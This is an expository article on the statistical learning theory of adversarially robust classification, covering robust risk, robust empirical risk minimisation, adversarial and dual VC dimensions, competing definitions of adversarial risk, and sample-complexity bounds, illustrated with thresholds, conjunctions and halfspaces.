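# PAC learnability and complexity measures for adversarially robust classification

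## What does it mean to learn a robust classifier?

Adversarially robust PAC learning is the branch of statistical learning theory that studies classifiers whose answers must stay correct when someone deliberately alters their inputs. Researchers in this area study how many training examples are needed to learn such a classifier and what kind of algorithm can find one. The subject grew out of adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that a trained classifier gets them wrong. An image classifier may recognise a photograph and then fail on a copy whose pixels differ by amounts no viewer would notice. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) gives the physical example of small stickers on traffic signs that fool a self-driving car. Researchers have studied such attacks for more than two decades, but as Hanneke and Shaeiri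 recount in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), the attacks received wide attention only with work on image classifiers from 2013 onwards. Attacks have since spread to voice recognition and to the "jailbreak" prompts that people use against large language models. Stronger attacks have defeated many of the defences that engineers proposed, which is one reason to want theorems about robustness.

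The usual framework is the one in Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro's *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019). Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and a label, +1 or −1, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The learner, or training algorithm, receives n unaltered examples and outputs a classifier. The classifier is then tested on new examples from the same distribution, but an adversary may first replace the input x with any z in a set U(x). The learner is given U, which is called the perturbation map. For images, U(x) is often the set of all images whose pixel values are each within a small radius r of those in x. The theory requires only that U(x) is never empty.

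A much simpler case can illustrate most of the definitions. Suppose the inputs are numbers on a line and each classifier is a threshold h_θ that outputs +1 when x ≥ θ and −1 otherwise. The adversary may move an input by at most r in either direction, so U(x) is the interval from x − r to x + r.

"Robust learning" also has an older meaning. In the malicious-noise and nasty-noise models, and in research on data poisoning, the adversary corrupts the training set and leaves the test inputs alone. Here the adversary alters only the test inputs, and a guarantee against one kind of adversary does not imply a guarantee against the other. Xu and Mannor (2012) used the word in yet another sense: they designed learners around a robustness property but bounded the ordinary error on unaltered inputs.

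### Learning without an adversary

The robust definitions closely follow the ordinary ones, which come first here. A hypothesis class H is a set of candidate classifiers, such as all thresholds or all neural networks of a given shape. The risk of a classifier is the probability that it mislabels a random example. In the realizable setting, some member of H has zero risk. Under Leslie Valiant's 1984 notion of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, H is learnable in this setting if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, there are an algorithm and a sample size n such that, given n examples from any realizable distribution, the algorithm outputs a classifier of risk at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The smallest such n is the sample complexity.

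Both allowances are necessary. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) point out in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a random sample may happen to contain the same point over and over, and δ allows for that possibility. Even a good sample is finite and misses some fine detail of the distribution, so ε allows for a small error. The agnostic setting drops the assumption that H contains a perfect classifier. No learner can then guarantee a small risk, so the learner is instead required to achieve a risk at most ε above that of the best classifier in H.

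The obvious algorithm is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the hypothesis in H with the fewest mistakes on the training set. The classical reason it works is uniform convergence. Suppose the sample is large enough that training error and true risk differ by at most ε/2 for every hypothesis in H at once. Then the risk of ERM's choice is at most its training error plus ε/2. Its training error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis in H, which is at most that hypothesis's risk plus ε/2. The risk of ERM's choice is therefore within ε of the lowest risk in H.

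For a finite class H, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that log(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²) examples are enough to bring every hypothesis's training error within ε of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ. With a thousand hypotheses, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is 2,442 examples. The bound is infinite for an infinite class such as thresholds, so the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is used to measure complexity instead of the number of hypotheses.

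H shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning labels to them, some hypothesis in H produces exactly those labels. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Thresholds shatter any single point. They cannot shatter two points a < b, because labelling a with +1 and b with −1 would need θ ≤ a and θ > b together, so d = 1. What makes the number useful is a counting lemma, due to Sauer and Shelah, by which a class of VC dimension d can label n points in at most

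C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

ways, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. This grows like n^d, far more slowly than the 2^n conceivable labellings. For thresholds it gives n + 1, the number of gaps into which θ can fall. An infinite class with finite d therefore shows only a modest number of distinct behaviours on any sample, and the argument for finite classes can be repaired to cover it.

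If d is infinite, learning fails. Take 2n points that H shatters and show the learner only n of them. The labels it has seen carry no information about the rest. By the "no free lunch" theorem in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, some labelling then leaves the learner with risk of at least 1/8, with probability at least 1/7. A class that shatters sets of every size defeats every learner in this way, whatever n is. So a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the best possible sample sizes, up to constant factors, are

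realizable: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε
agnostic: (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Halving the target error doubles the data needed in the realizable setting and quadruples it in the agnostic setting. ERM already achieves the best rate in the agnostic setting. In the realizable setting it can need an extra factor of log(1/ε) on the d term, and Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, note that the same holds for every algorithm that must output a member of H. Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, removed this factor by taking a majority vote among classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the sample. The saving is only logarithmic, which helps explain why few people worried about the restriction to H before work on adversarial robustness began.

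### Adding the adversary

The robust risk of a classifier h is the probability that a random example (x, y) has some z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk is ordinary risk. This definition assumes that y is the correct label for every point in U(x). Other definitions of adversarial risk do not, and can lead to different conclusions.

Take six points on the line, each with probability 1/6, and the threshold θ = 5 against an adversary of radius r = 1.

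| x | Label | Inputs within the adversary's reach | h₅ on the clean input | Robust error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 to 2 | correct | no |
| 3 | −1 | 2 to 4 | correct | no |
| 4.5 | −1 | 3.5 to 5.5 | correct | yes |
| 5.5 | +1 | 4.5 to 6.5 | correct | yes |
| 7 | +1 | 6 to 8 | correct | no |
| 9 | +1 | 8 to 10 | correct | no |

The ordinary risk is zero. The robust risk is 2/6, because the adversary can push 4.5 above the threshold and 5.5 below it. In general, when a threshold classifies all clean data correctly, its robust risk is the probability that an input lies between θ − r and θ + r.

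Robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), the counterpart of ERM, picks the hypothesis in H with the fewest robust errors on the training set. If the six points are the training set, the two rules never choose the same θ. ERM can choose any θ above 4.5 and up to 5.5, since all of these make no ordinary errors, but each makes two robust errors. RERM chooses a θ above 4 and up to 4.5, or above 5.5 and up to 6, which makes only one robust error but mislabels one clean point. If the radius is reduced to 0.4, both rules can choose any θ strictly between 4.9 and 5.1, because these values have zero robust risk.

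Robust PAC learning uses the earlier definitions with robust risk in place of risk. In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero robust risk, and the learner must reach robust risk at most ε. In the agnostic setting, it must come within ε of the lowest robust risk in H. Whether a problem is realizable depends on U as well as on H and the data. For example, the six points are realizable at r = 0.4 but not at r = 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved in September 2026 that the number of examples given by the two classical rates above still suffices, up to constants, for any U.

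A proper learner must output a member of H, but their learner is improper, so it may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of H. For thresholds, this freedom doesn't help, because a majority vote among an odd number of thresholds is just the threshold at their median. But a majority vote among intervals may not be an interval. For example, if three classifiers output +1 on the intervals from 0 to 10, from 0 to 2, and from 8 to 10, their majority vote outputs +1 only from 0 to 2 and from 8 to 10, which no single interval can do.

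Nobody can run RERM exactly on a large neural network, so practitioners approximate it with adversarial training. At each step, an attack algorithm searches U(x) for altered copies of the training inputs that the current network gets wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to fit those copies. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats such methods as heuristics that implement RERM, and Hanneke and Shaeiri likewise take RERM as the formal version of adversarial training. The two match only loosely, because the attack may miss the worst z, which makes the robust training error look lower than it is, and because the training procedure reduces a smooth surrogate loss instead of the number of mistakes. A theorem about RERM therefore applies to adversarial training only to the extent that the approximation holds.

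### The robust loss class

RERM inherits the guarantee that uniform convergence gives to ERM, by the same three-step argument, provided that robust error on the training set is close to robust risk for every hypothesis at once. Whether this holds depends on the robust loss class, which contains, for each h in H, the function that maps an example (x, y) to 1 if h makes a robust error on it and to 0 otherwise. Let v be the VC dimension of this class, also called the adversarial VC dimension. Montasser's thesis records the standard result that a sample of order (v + log(1/δ))/ε² brings training and true robust error within ε of each other for every h in H. RERM is therefore a successful robust learner if v is finite.

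For thresholds, a positive example is safe from the adversary exactly when x − r ≥ θ, and a negative one exactly when x + r < θ. If we shift every positive example left by r and every negative example right by r, a robust error on the original data becomes an ordinary error on the shifted data. At r = 1, the six points become negatives at 2, 4 and 5.5 and positives at 4.5, 6 and 8. One negative now lies to the right of one positive, so no threshold classifies all six correctly. Each shifted example splits the possible values of θ at a single place, so two examples allow at most three of the four possible error patterns, and v = 1 for every radius. Thresholds are therefore no harder to learn robustly than ordinarily. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the same technique in their agnostic proof, where the learner has to choose a cut-off on a numerical score.

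The trick works because the worst perturbation of an example is the same for every threshold. A positive example is always most at risk when it moves left. In most classes the worst z changes with the hypothesis, so there is no single shifted data set to learn from. Montasser and colleagues note that robust learning cannot, in general, be rewritten as ordinary learning with a modified class or loss. In ordinary learning v equals d, so a finite d is enough for ERM, but with an adversary v can be arbitrarily larger than d.

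### Swapping points and hypotheses

The last quantity, the dual VC dimension d*, matters for learners that vote. In ordinary shattering, a set of points is shattered if the hypotheses can label it in every possible way. Dual shattering swaps the roles, so a set of hypotheses is shattered if every combination of labels is produced by those hypotheses on some point. The dual VC dimension is the size of the largest such set. *Primal and Dual Combinatorial Dimensions* (Kleer and Simon, 2021) describes this swap as transposing a matrix. The matrix below represents a class of three hypotheses on eight points.

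| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | x₆ | x₇ | x₈ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| h₂ | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| h₃ | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Here d = 1 because a single point such as x₂ receives both labels, but no two points can be shattered. Shattering two points would take four different rows, one for each pair of labels, and there are only three. The value of d* is 3 because all eight combinations of three signs appear in the columns, so the points shatter the whole set of hypotheses.

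That is as far apart as the two numbers can be when d = 1. Patrick Assouad proved in 1983 that d* ≤ 2^(d+1) − 1. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) gives a short proof sketch. Suppose the points shatter a set of 2^(d+1) hypotheses, and give each hypothesis a different string of d + 1 signs. For each position, there is a point that every hypothesis labels with the sign at that position in its string. These d + 1 points then receive every possible string of labels, so H shatters them, which contradicts the definition of d. The bound also holds with d and d* swapped, so d is finite exactly when d* is, as *Communication Complexity of Universal Features* (2026) notes.

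*Dual VC Dimension Obstructs Sample Compression by Embeddings* (2024) confirms that classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 exist. A table with 2^(d+1) − 1 rows and every possible column defines such a class, but this construction is contrived. Thresholds have d* = 1, since no point can lie below the smaller of two thresholds and above the larger. Montasser's 2026 paper gives d* = d for halfspaces, which divide space along a flat boundary, and bounds d* by a polynomial in d for feed-forward networks with threshold units.

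The dual dimension d* matters for robustness because a vote must be correct at every z in U(x), which may be infinite. Suppose a learner replaces a vote among an enormous number of hypotheses with a vote among a small random sample of them. The share of votes for +1 must then stay nearly the same at all points simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with points and hypotheses exchanged, so d* replaces d. Hanneke and Shaeiri calculate that a sample of order (d* + log(1/η))/τ² voters keeps every vote share within τ of its original value with probability at least 1 − η.

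## Does the definition of adversarial risk change what can be learned?

Under robust risk, an attack succeeds when the classifier's answer on the altered input differs from the original input's label. This makes sense when the alterations are too small to change the right answer. But if an adversary turns a handwritten 3 into an 8 by adding two strokes, robust risk penalises the classifier for answering "8". Other definitions avoid this problem, and some very simple classes are learnable under some definitions but not others.

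Suppose a true concept c gives the correct label of every possible input, including the altered ones. U(x) is usually a ball around x, which gives two of the three main definitions their names:

constant in the ball: Pr[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(x)]
exact in the ball: Pr[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ c(z)]
prediction change: Pr[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x)]

The constant-in-the-ball risk is robust risk with y = c(x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls the exact-in-the-ball version error-region risk, because the adversary succeeds by moving the input into the region where h and c disagree. Prediction-change risk doesn't depend on the true labels. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (Lange and Vasilyan, 2025) calls it the boundary volume, which is the probability that an input lies within distance r of a point that h labels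 differently.

The threshold h₅ shows how the values differ. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 10, r = 1, and the true concept be a threshold in one of three places.

| True threshold | Ordinary risk of h₅ | Constant in the ball | Exact in the ball | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

In the top row h₅ is the true classifier, so it is never wrong and its exact-in-the-ball risk is zero. The other two definitions still count every input between 4 and 6. In the bottom row h₅ is wrong between 3 and 5. The adversary can push any input between 2 and 6 into that region, so the exact-in-the-ball risk is 0.4. An input at 2.5 doesn't count under the constant-in-the-ball definition, because h₅ gives it its original label, −1, wherever the adversary moves it. Prediction change is 0.2 in every row because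 it depends only on h₅.

Lange and Vasilyan point out that ordinary risk plus boundary volume is an upper bound on robust risk. If some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, then either h is wrong at x, or it is right at x and gives a different label at z. When there are only two labels and U(x) contains x, neither term can exceed robust risk, so the sum is at most twice the robust risk.

Diochnos and colleagues also show that the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball definitions are equivalent if no permitted alteration changes the true label. If h is also correct on every unaltered input, the prediction-change definition is equivalent to both.

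### Measuring the gap on bit strings

Diochnos and colleagues compared the three definitions on uniformly random strings of p bits, which the adversary attacks by flipping bits. The hypothesis h and the target concept c are monotone conjunctions, which output +1 exactly when every bit in a chosen set is 1. The sizes of their sets are |h| and |c|. The average number of flips an adversary needs for a successful attack is |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) under prediction change and between |h|/4 and |h| + 1/2 under constant in the ball. Under exact in the ball, it is between min(|h|, |c|)/16 and min(|h|, |c|) + 1, unless h = c, when no attack can succeed.

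Their experiments used p = 100 and a textbook algorithm called FIND-S, which starts with the conjunction of all 100 bits and, at each positive example, drops the bits that are 0 in that example. A target that checks 20 bits is positive on about one string in a million, so a training set of 7,232 examples almost never contained a positive one, and the algorithm kept all 100 bits. The resulting h had a very small ordinary risk. It also looked very robust under prediction change and constant in the ball, needing about 50 flips, because a random string has about 50 zeros and h outputs +1 only when every bit is 1. Under exact in the ball, about 10 flips were enough. The adversary only has to change the zeros among the 20 bits that c checks to ones, which makes the true label +1 while h still outputs −1. A second algorithm, which never used more than 8 bits, showed little difference between the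 definitions for targets of this length, because its h was shorter than c.

Diochnos and colleagues then proved a limit for every classifier and every concept on uniform bit strings. If the ordinary risk is μ, then for large p an adversary can raise the exact-in-the-ball risk to μ′ with about

√p · (Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)) / 2

flips, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Going from 1% to 50% takes about 1.17√p flips and going from 1% to 99% takes about 2.34√p. At p = 10,000 these are 117 and 234 bits. The proof rests on an isoperimetric inequality: among all sets of strings of a given size, balls grow the least when one adds every string within r flips. The error region must therefore grow at least as fast as a ball. As the authors acknowledge, the bound covers a distribution that looks nothing like images or speech.

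### One flipped bit defeats every distribution-free learner

In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) asked how many examples a learner needs under the exact-in-the-ball definition. They required a sample size polynomial in p, 1/ε and 1/δ that works for every distribution, and they allowed improper learners. They proved that only trivial classes are learnable against an adversary who can flip a single bit. A trivial class has at most two concepts, and if it has two, they disagree on every input.

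In their simplest example, c₁ outputs +1 when the first bit is 1, c₂ does the same with the second bit, and the first two bits are always equal under the data distribution. Both concepts label every training example identically, so a learner can't tell which one is true, however much data it sees. This doesn't matter for ordinary risk, because each concept has zero ordinary risk whichever one is true. But from any x the adversary can flip the first bit and reach a z on which c₁ and c₂ disagree, and whatever h outputs at z is wrong for one of them. The adversarial risk of h against c₁ plus its adversarial risk against c₂ is therefore at least 1. If a fair coin picks the true concept, the expected adversarial risk is at least 1/2.

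This distribution gives no probability to strings whose first two bits differ, and one might object to that. The proof for general classes uses a distribution that gives every string some probability but makes the informative strings so rare that a sample of polynomial size will probably miss them all.

### The logarithmic limit

Restricting the distribution helps, but the learner may still need a sample exponential in r, the number of bits the adversary can flip. For example, suppose two monotone conjunctions under the uniform distribution each check 2r bits, with no bit in common. Each is positive on a fraction 2^(−2r) of strings, so a sample much smaller than 2^(2r) will probably contain only negative examples, whichever conjunction is true. In at least half of all strings, r or more of the bits checked by the first conjunction are 1. The adversary can set the rest to 1 with at most r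 flips, which makes the first conjunction positive, while the second almost always remains negative. The two conjunctions therefore have risk at least about 1/2 against each other, and the learner has to guess between them.

In *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau (2023) uses this to prove a lower bound of 2^(κr) examples for any κ below 2, once p and the budget r are large enough. Ordinary learning of conjunctions needs a number of examples proportional to p. If r grows faster than log p, the lower bound outgrows every polynomial in p.

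Below that limit, the algorithm that Diochnos and colleagues tested is already a robust learner. Gourdeau and colleagues proved this for log-Lipschitz distributions, under which flipping one bit changes a string's probability by at most a constant factor α (α = 1 for the uniform distribution). If the target c is short, with length of order log p, positive examples are common enough for the algorithm to recover it exactly. If c is longer, an adversary with about log p flips can rarely make it positive. The algorithm never drops a bit that c checks, so its hypothesis h can be positive only where c is. For almost every x, both are then negative throughout U(x) and therefore agree there, even though h may be the wrong conjunction.

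Gourdeau's thesis extends the logarithmic limit to k-decision lists, for each fixed k. A decision list checks a series of conditions in order and outputs the label of the first one that holds. In a k-decision list, each condition is a conjunction of at most k bits or their negations. The main step is to show that if the error region has a small enough probability, then so does the set of all strings within log p flips of it, so an ordinary learner run at a stricter accuracy is also robust. The bound is polynomial in 1/ε, but its exponent grows as 8^k(1 + α)^(2k²). Monotone lists have a much smaller exponent, of order k²(1 + α)².

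Some classes have no such limit. A parity function indicates whether the number of 1s in a chosen set of bits is odd or even. Under log-Lipschitz distributions, a learner can identify the true parity exactly, and its exact-in-the-ball risk is then zero even if the adversary may flip all p bits. Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the same function has a risk of 1 against itself, because flipping any one bit in the set changes its output, so neither definition is harder for every class.

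### What local queries restore

The learner in these results sees only random examples, whereas the adversary knows the value of c at every point. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022), by Gourdeau and the same three co-authors, studies two ways to give the learner more information about c.

The weaker one is a local membership query, in which the learner asks for the true label of a point near a training example. Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade proposed such queries in 2013, partly because algorithms that could query any input tended to choose ones that human labellers found meaningless. Local membership queries don't raise the logarithmic limit. For conjunctions under the uniform distribution, a learner with 2^r examples and 2^(r−1) queries still fails, because each negative answer rules out only a small share of the possible targets.

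In a local equivalence query, the learner submits a hypothesis and a training example, and learns whether the hypothesis agrees with the target concept c everywhere within distance λ of that example. If it doesn't, the learner receives a point of disagreement. Whether these queries make robust learning possible depends on whether λ is at least r, the farthest the adversary can move an example. Suppose λ < r and every training example is the all-zero string. A conjunction of the first r bits and a conjunction of the first r + 1 bits agree on every string with fewer than r ones, so the learner can't use these queries to distinguish them. But they disagree on the string whose first r bits are 1 and whose other bits are 0, which the adversary can reach.

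With λ = r, distribution-free learning becomes possible again for many classes, because the learner can find its exact-in-the-ball errors on the training set and so run the counterpart of RERM. For a finite class, (log|H| + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough. For an infinite class, Gourdeau replaces log|H| with the VC dimension of the exact-in-the-ball loss, times log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. For halfspaces on p real-valued inputs, that dimension is at most of order p³. Gourdeau also bounds the number of queries by the number of mistakes a learner can make when examples arrive one at a time. For halfspaces on real inputs, the number of mistakes is unbounded unless the adversary's precision is finite.

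### Why the positive theorems survive

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that finite VC dimension is enough for robust learning under any distribution and any U. The class of single-bit concepts has finite VC dimension for each p, so the two results may seem to contradict each other.

The two definitions of adversarial risk use different losses, and the learner has different information about each. Under robust risk, the required label at every point of U(x) is y for a training example (x, y), so the learner can compute its robust training error from the sample and U alone. Under exact-in-the-ball risk, the required label at a point z is c(z), which the learner may not be able to determine from the sample.

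"Realizable" also means something different under each definition. For robust risk, it means that some hypothesis has zero robust risk. In Gourdeau's work, it means only that c belongs to the class, which guarantees that c has zero exact-in-the-ball risk but not that c is constant on U(x). If c has zero robust risk, then it is constant on U(x) for almost every x, the two losses are equal, and the positive theorem applies to both.

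The example with c₁ and c₂ violates that condition. Flipping the one bit that a single-bit concept depends on always changes its output, so every hypothesis in the class has a robust risk of 1. The agnostic theorem still holds, but it guarantees a risk within ε of 1, which any classifier achieves.

The two definitions differ even more on the hard conjunctions. Let r = 10, so that the target depends on 20 bits, and let the learner always output −1. Its robust risk is the chance that a random string is positive, about one in a million. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is the chance that the adversary can make the string positive with at most 10 flips, about 59%. The problem therefore needs no data under robust risk, but a sample that grows exponentially with r under exact-in-the-ball risk.

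### Which definition fits which problem

Diochnos and colleagues argue for exact in the ball as the default because it is the only one of the three definitions that guarantees that a successful attack produces a mistake. It also always gives the true concept zero risk. Constant in the ball can rank a bad classifier above the true concept. For example, when the concept is a conjunction of three bits, the distribution is uniform and the adversary can flip one bit, the true concept has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1/2, while the classifier that always outputs −1 has a risk of 1/8. As r approaches p, minimising constant-in-the-ball risk pushes the learner towards a constant function, whereas minimising exact-in-the-ball risk pushes it towards c. Diochnos and colleagues respond to the complaint that nobody can evaluate c(z) in practice by arguing that defining the risk is separate from approximating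 it.

That complaint still matters to anyone who has to train a classifier. Constant in the ball needs only the labels already in the sample, and it makes sense even when no true concept exists and labels are partly random. Gourdeau, who works with the exact version, says the choice should depend on the problem, and compares two standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, boats and dogs are different enough that a small perturbation doesn't change the label. In MNIST, some of the handwritten digits are ambiguous even before they are perturbed. When the pixel changes are too small for a viewer to notice, the two definitions agree, so using constant in the ball has no drawback.

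Boundary volume can be estimated without labels, given unlabelled inputs and enough computing power. It doesn't measure accuracy, since a classifier that always outputs +1 has a boundary volume of zero regardless of how many inputs it misclassifies. Lange and Vasilyan's algorithm for learning halfspaces therefore bounds both boundary volume and ordinary risk.

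## When is it enough to minimise robust error on the training set?

RERM succeeds whenever v, the VC dimension of the robust loss class, is finite. This dimension depends on both H and the perturbation map U. In *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) developed a way to calculate v and showed by example that it can equal, exceed or fall below the ordinary VC dimension d.

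### A third output, "always wrong"

They build the adversary into each hypothesis h by defining a corrupted hypothesis. At x, it outputs +1 if h outputs +1 on the whole of U(x), −1 if h outputs −1 on the whole of U(x), and ⊥ if h outputs both labels in U(x). An output of ⊥ counts as an error whatever the label of x, because the adversary can then find a z in U(x) that h mislabels. For the threshold θ = 5 and radius r = 1, the corrupted hypothesis outputs −1 below 4, +1 from 6 upwards, and ⊥ in between.

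The corrupted hypothesis makes an ordinary error exactly where h makes a robust error, so its ordinary risk equals the robust risk of h. Cullina and colleagues can therefore use standard proofs, but the problem is not ordinary binary classification, because no example has the label ⊥.

The third output, ⊥, also changes what shattering means. In ordinary learning, a class that produces every labelling of some points also produces every pattern of errors on them, whatever their true labels are. But ⊥ is an error under either label, so whether the corrupted hypotheses produce every pattern of errors can depend on the true labels. The adversarial VC dimension v is therefore the largest number of labelled examples on which they produce every such pattern.

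The sample bound follows in three steps. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the corrupted hypotheses produce at most (en/v)^v error patterns on n examples, if n ≥ v. A lemma due to Pascal Massart states that N patterns on n examples have a Rademacher complexity, which measures how well they can match random signs, of at most √(2 log N / n). A standard bound then limits RERM's excess robust risk, with probability at least 1 − δ, to

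2√(2v log(en/v) / n) + √(32 log(4/δ) / n).

For v = 3, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, this is about 0.096. RERM needs a sample of order (v log(v/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² to bring it below ε. A more careful argument called chaining removes the log(v/ε) factor.

The bound applies only to the gap between the hypothesis RERM returns and the best one in H. A stronger adversary can never lower the robust risk of any classifier, but it can increase or decrease v, and the gap with it.

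### Halfspaces

A halfspace classifier outputs the sign of a·x − b, where a is a vector of p weights and b is a number. Without an adversary, the VC dimension of this class is p + 1. Suppose the adversary can add to x any vector from a fixed set B that is closed, convex and symmetric about the origin. Cullina and colleagues proved that

v = p + 1 − dim(V),

where V is the largest linear subspace inside B. A ball of radius r in any of the usual norms is bounded, so it contains no line and V has dimension zero. Hence v = p + 1 for every radius, and RERM learns halfspaces robustly with the same order of worst-case sample size as ERM needs to learn them ordinarily.

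The shifting trick that worked for thresholds can't prove this, because the worst perturbation changes with a. The proof uses distances instead. It measures length so that B is the unit ball, and defines the signed distance of an example (x, y) as the distance from x to the boundary, with a plus sign if h labels x correctly and a minus sign if not. The halfspace is robustly correct on the example exactly when the signed distance is greater than 1. The formula for it is

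y(a·x − b) / ‖a‖\*,

where ‖a‖\* is the largest value of a·z over all z in B. Multiplying a and b by the same positive number leaves the classifier unchanged, so we can choose the scale that makes ‖a‖\* equal to 1. The signed distance is then y(a·x − b), which is linear in the p + 1 numbers that make up a and b. After this rescaling, the adversary has the same effect on every halfspace: a correct answer needs a signed distance above 1 instead of above 0.

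Take n examples with n > p + 1. Each halfspace gives a list u of n signed distances, and by linearity all these lists lie in a subspace of dimension at most p + 1. Choose a nonzero vector w perpendicular to that subspace, with its sign set so that its entries sum to at least zero. No halfspace can be robustly correct on exactly the examples where w is positive. If one were, u_i − 1 would be positive where w_i is positive and at most zero elsewhere, so the sum of w_i(u_i − 1) would be positive. But the sum of w_i u_i is zero, so this sum equals minus the sum of the w_i, which is at most zero. Halfspaces therefore cannot produce every error pattern on n examples, so v ≤ p + 1. For the matching lower bound, take p + 1 points that halfspaces shatter and spread them out until the adversary's reach is small compared with the distances to the boundaries.

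For other classes, it helps to separate ordinary errors from changes of label within U(x), as with boundary volume. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) uses this split to show that a proper learner can learn H robustly if H and the collection of regions where each hypothesis changes its label within U(x) both have finite VC dimension. Halfspaces with norm balls satisfy both conditions. Cullina and colleagues left open the value of v for neural networks.

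### When the adversary lowers or raises the dimension

The subtracted term dim(V) matters when the adversary can move x any distance in some directions. Suppose the adversary can set j of the p features to any value but change the others only slightly. If a halfspace gives any weight to one of the j features, the adversary can always push x across its boundary, so the corrupted hypothesis outputs ⊥ everywhere. Only halfspaces that ignore those features remain useful, and v = p + 1 − j. In the plane, for example, if the adversary controls the first feature, only thresholds on the second remain useful, in either direction, and v falls from 3 to 2. The best robust risk may be much higher as a result, but the learner needs fewer examples to approach it.

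Gourdeau found a more extreme drop under the exact-in-the-ball definition. If the adversary can flip up to p − 1 bits of a p-bit string, it can reach every string except the complement of x. So a hypothesis that disagrees with the true concept on two or more strings has an error at every x, and one that disagrees on a single string has an error at every x but one. No set of three inputs can produce all eight error patterns, so the dimension is at most 2 for any class, and it is exactly 2 for halfspaces.

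In the opposite direction, Cullina and colleagues used a class with d = 1 on the grid of points with p integer coordinates. Each hypothesis outputs +1 at one grid point and −1 everywhere else. No hypothesis outputs +1 at two points, so the class can't shatter a pair. The adversary can change every coordinate by at most 1. A hypothesis therefore makes a robust error on a negative example if the example lies within distance 1 of the hypothesis's positive point, where distance means the largest difference in any coordinate. The table shows the case p = 2 with negative examples at (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

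| Positive point of h | Distance to (−1, 1) | Distance to (1, −1) | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | both |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | first only |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | second only |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | neither |

All four patterns appear, so v is at least 2. In p dimensions, the same construction uses p negative examples, each with −1 in a different coordinate and 1 in the others. Together, the 2^p hypotheses whose positive points have only 0s and 1s as coordinates produce every error pattern on these examples. So v ≥ p, while d stays at 1.

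### Finite perturbation sets

Each perturbation set in the grid example contains 3^p points. More generally, suppose that U(x) contains at most k points for every x. This assumption does not require a notion of distance. For example, it holds for an adversary who may replace one word of a message with a word from a fixed list.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2018), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Robust Learning*, studied this case as a zero-sum game. The learner chooses a mixture of hypotheses from H, the adversary chooses a z in U(x), and the loss is the share of the mixture that mislabels z. They proved that a sample of order

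(d k log k + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough. The factor k arises because they treat the robust loss as the maximum of k ordinary losses, one for each position in a list of the points in U(x), and bound the Rademacher complexity of that maximum. Montasser and colleagues pointed out that the bound also applies to RERM, since the analysis rests on uniform convergence.

A simple counting argument gives a much better bound for RERM. The perturbation sets of n examples contain at most nk points altogether, and the labels that h gives to those points determine all its robust errors. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label nk points in at most (enk/d)^d ways, if nk ≥ d. Shattering n examples takes 2^n error patterns, so

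2^n ≤ (enk/d)^d,

and n can be at most of order d log k. Attias (2024), in *Advances in Robust Statistical Learning Theory*, gives this bound on v, and *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) has the slightly weaker d log(dk). With d = 10 and k = 1,000, the inequality limits v to 153. Raising k to a million raises the limit only to 260. The grid example shows that the logarithm can't be removed from a general bound on v, because there d = 1 and v is at least the logarithm of k to base 3.

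For some adversaries even log k is large. A colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 pixel values. If the adversary can move each by up to 8 steps on the usual 256-step scale, k can reach 17^3072, so log₂ k can reach about 12,557. For halfspaces on these images, d log₂ k is then about 39 million, whereas the halfspace theorem gives v = 3,073. The counting argument uses only the size of U(x), not its shape.

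Montasser and colleagues had already reached nearly log k in 2019, but with an improper learner. They didn't know whether RERM could match it, and the counting argument settled that question. Montasser and colleagues also showed that proper learners sometimes can't avoid a factor of log k, even when d = 1. In their construction, the perturbation sets must grow exponentially with m to force a proper learner to use m examples, so m is of order log k.

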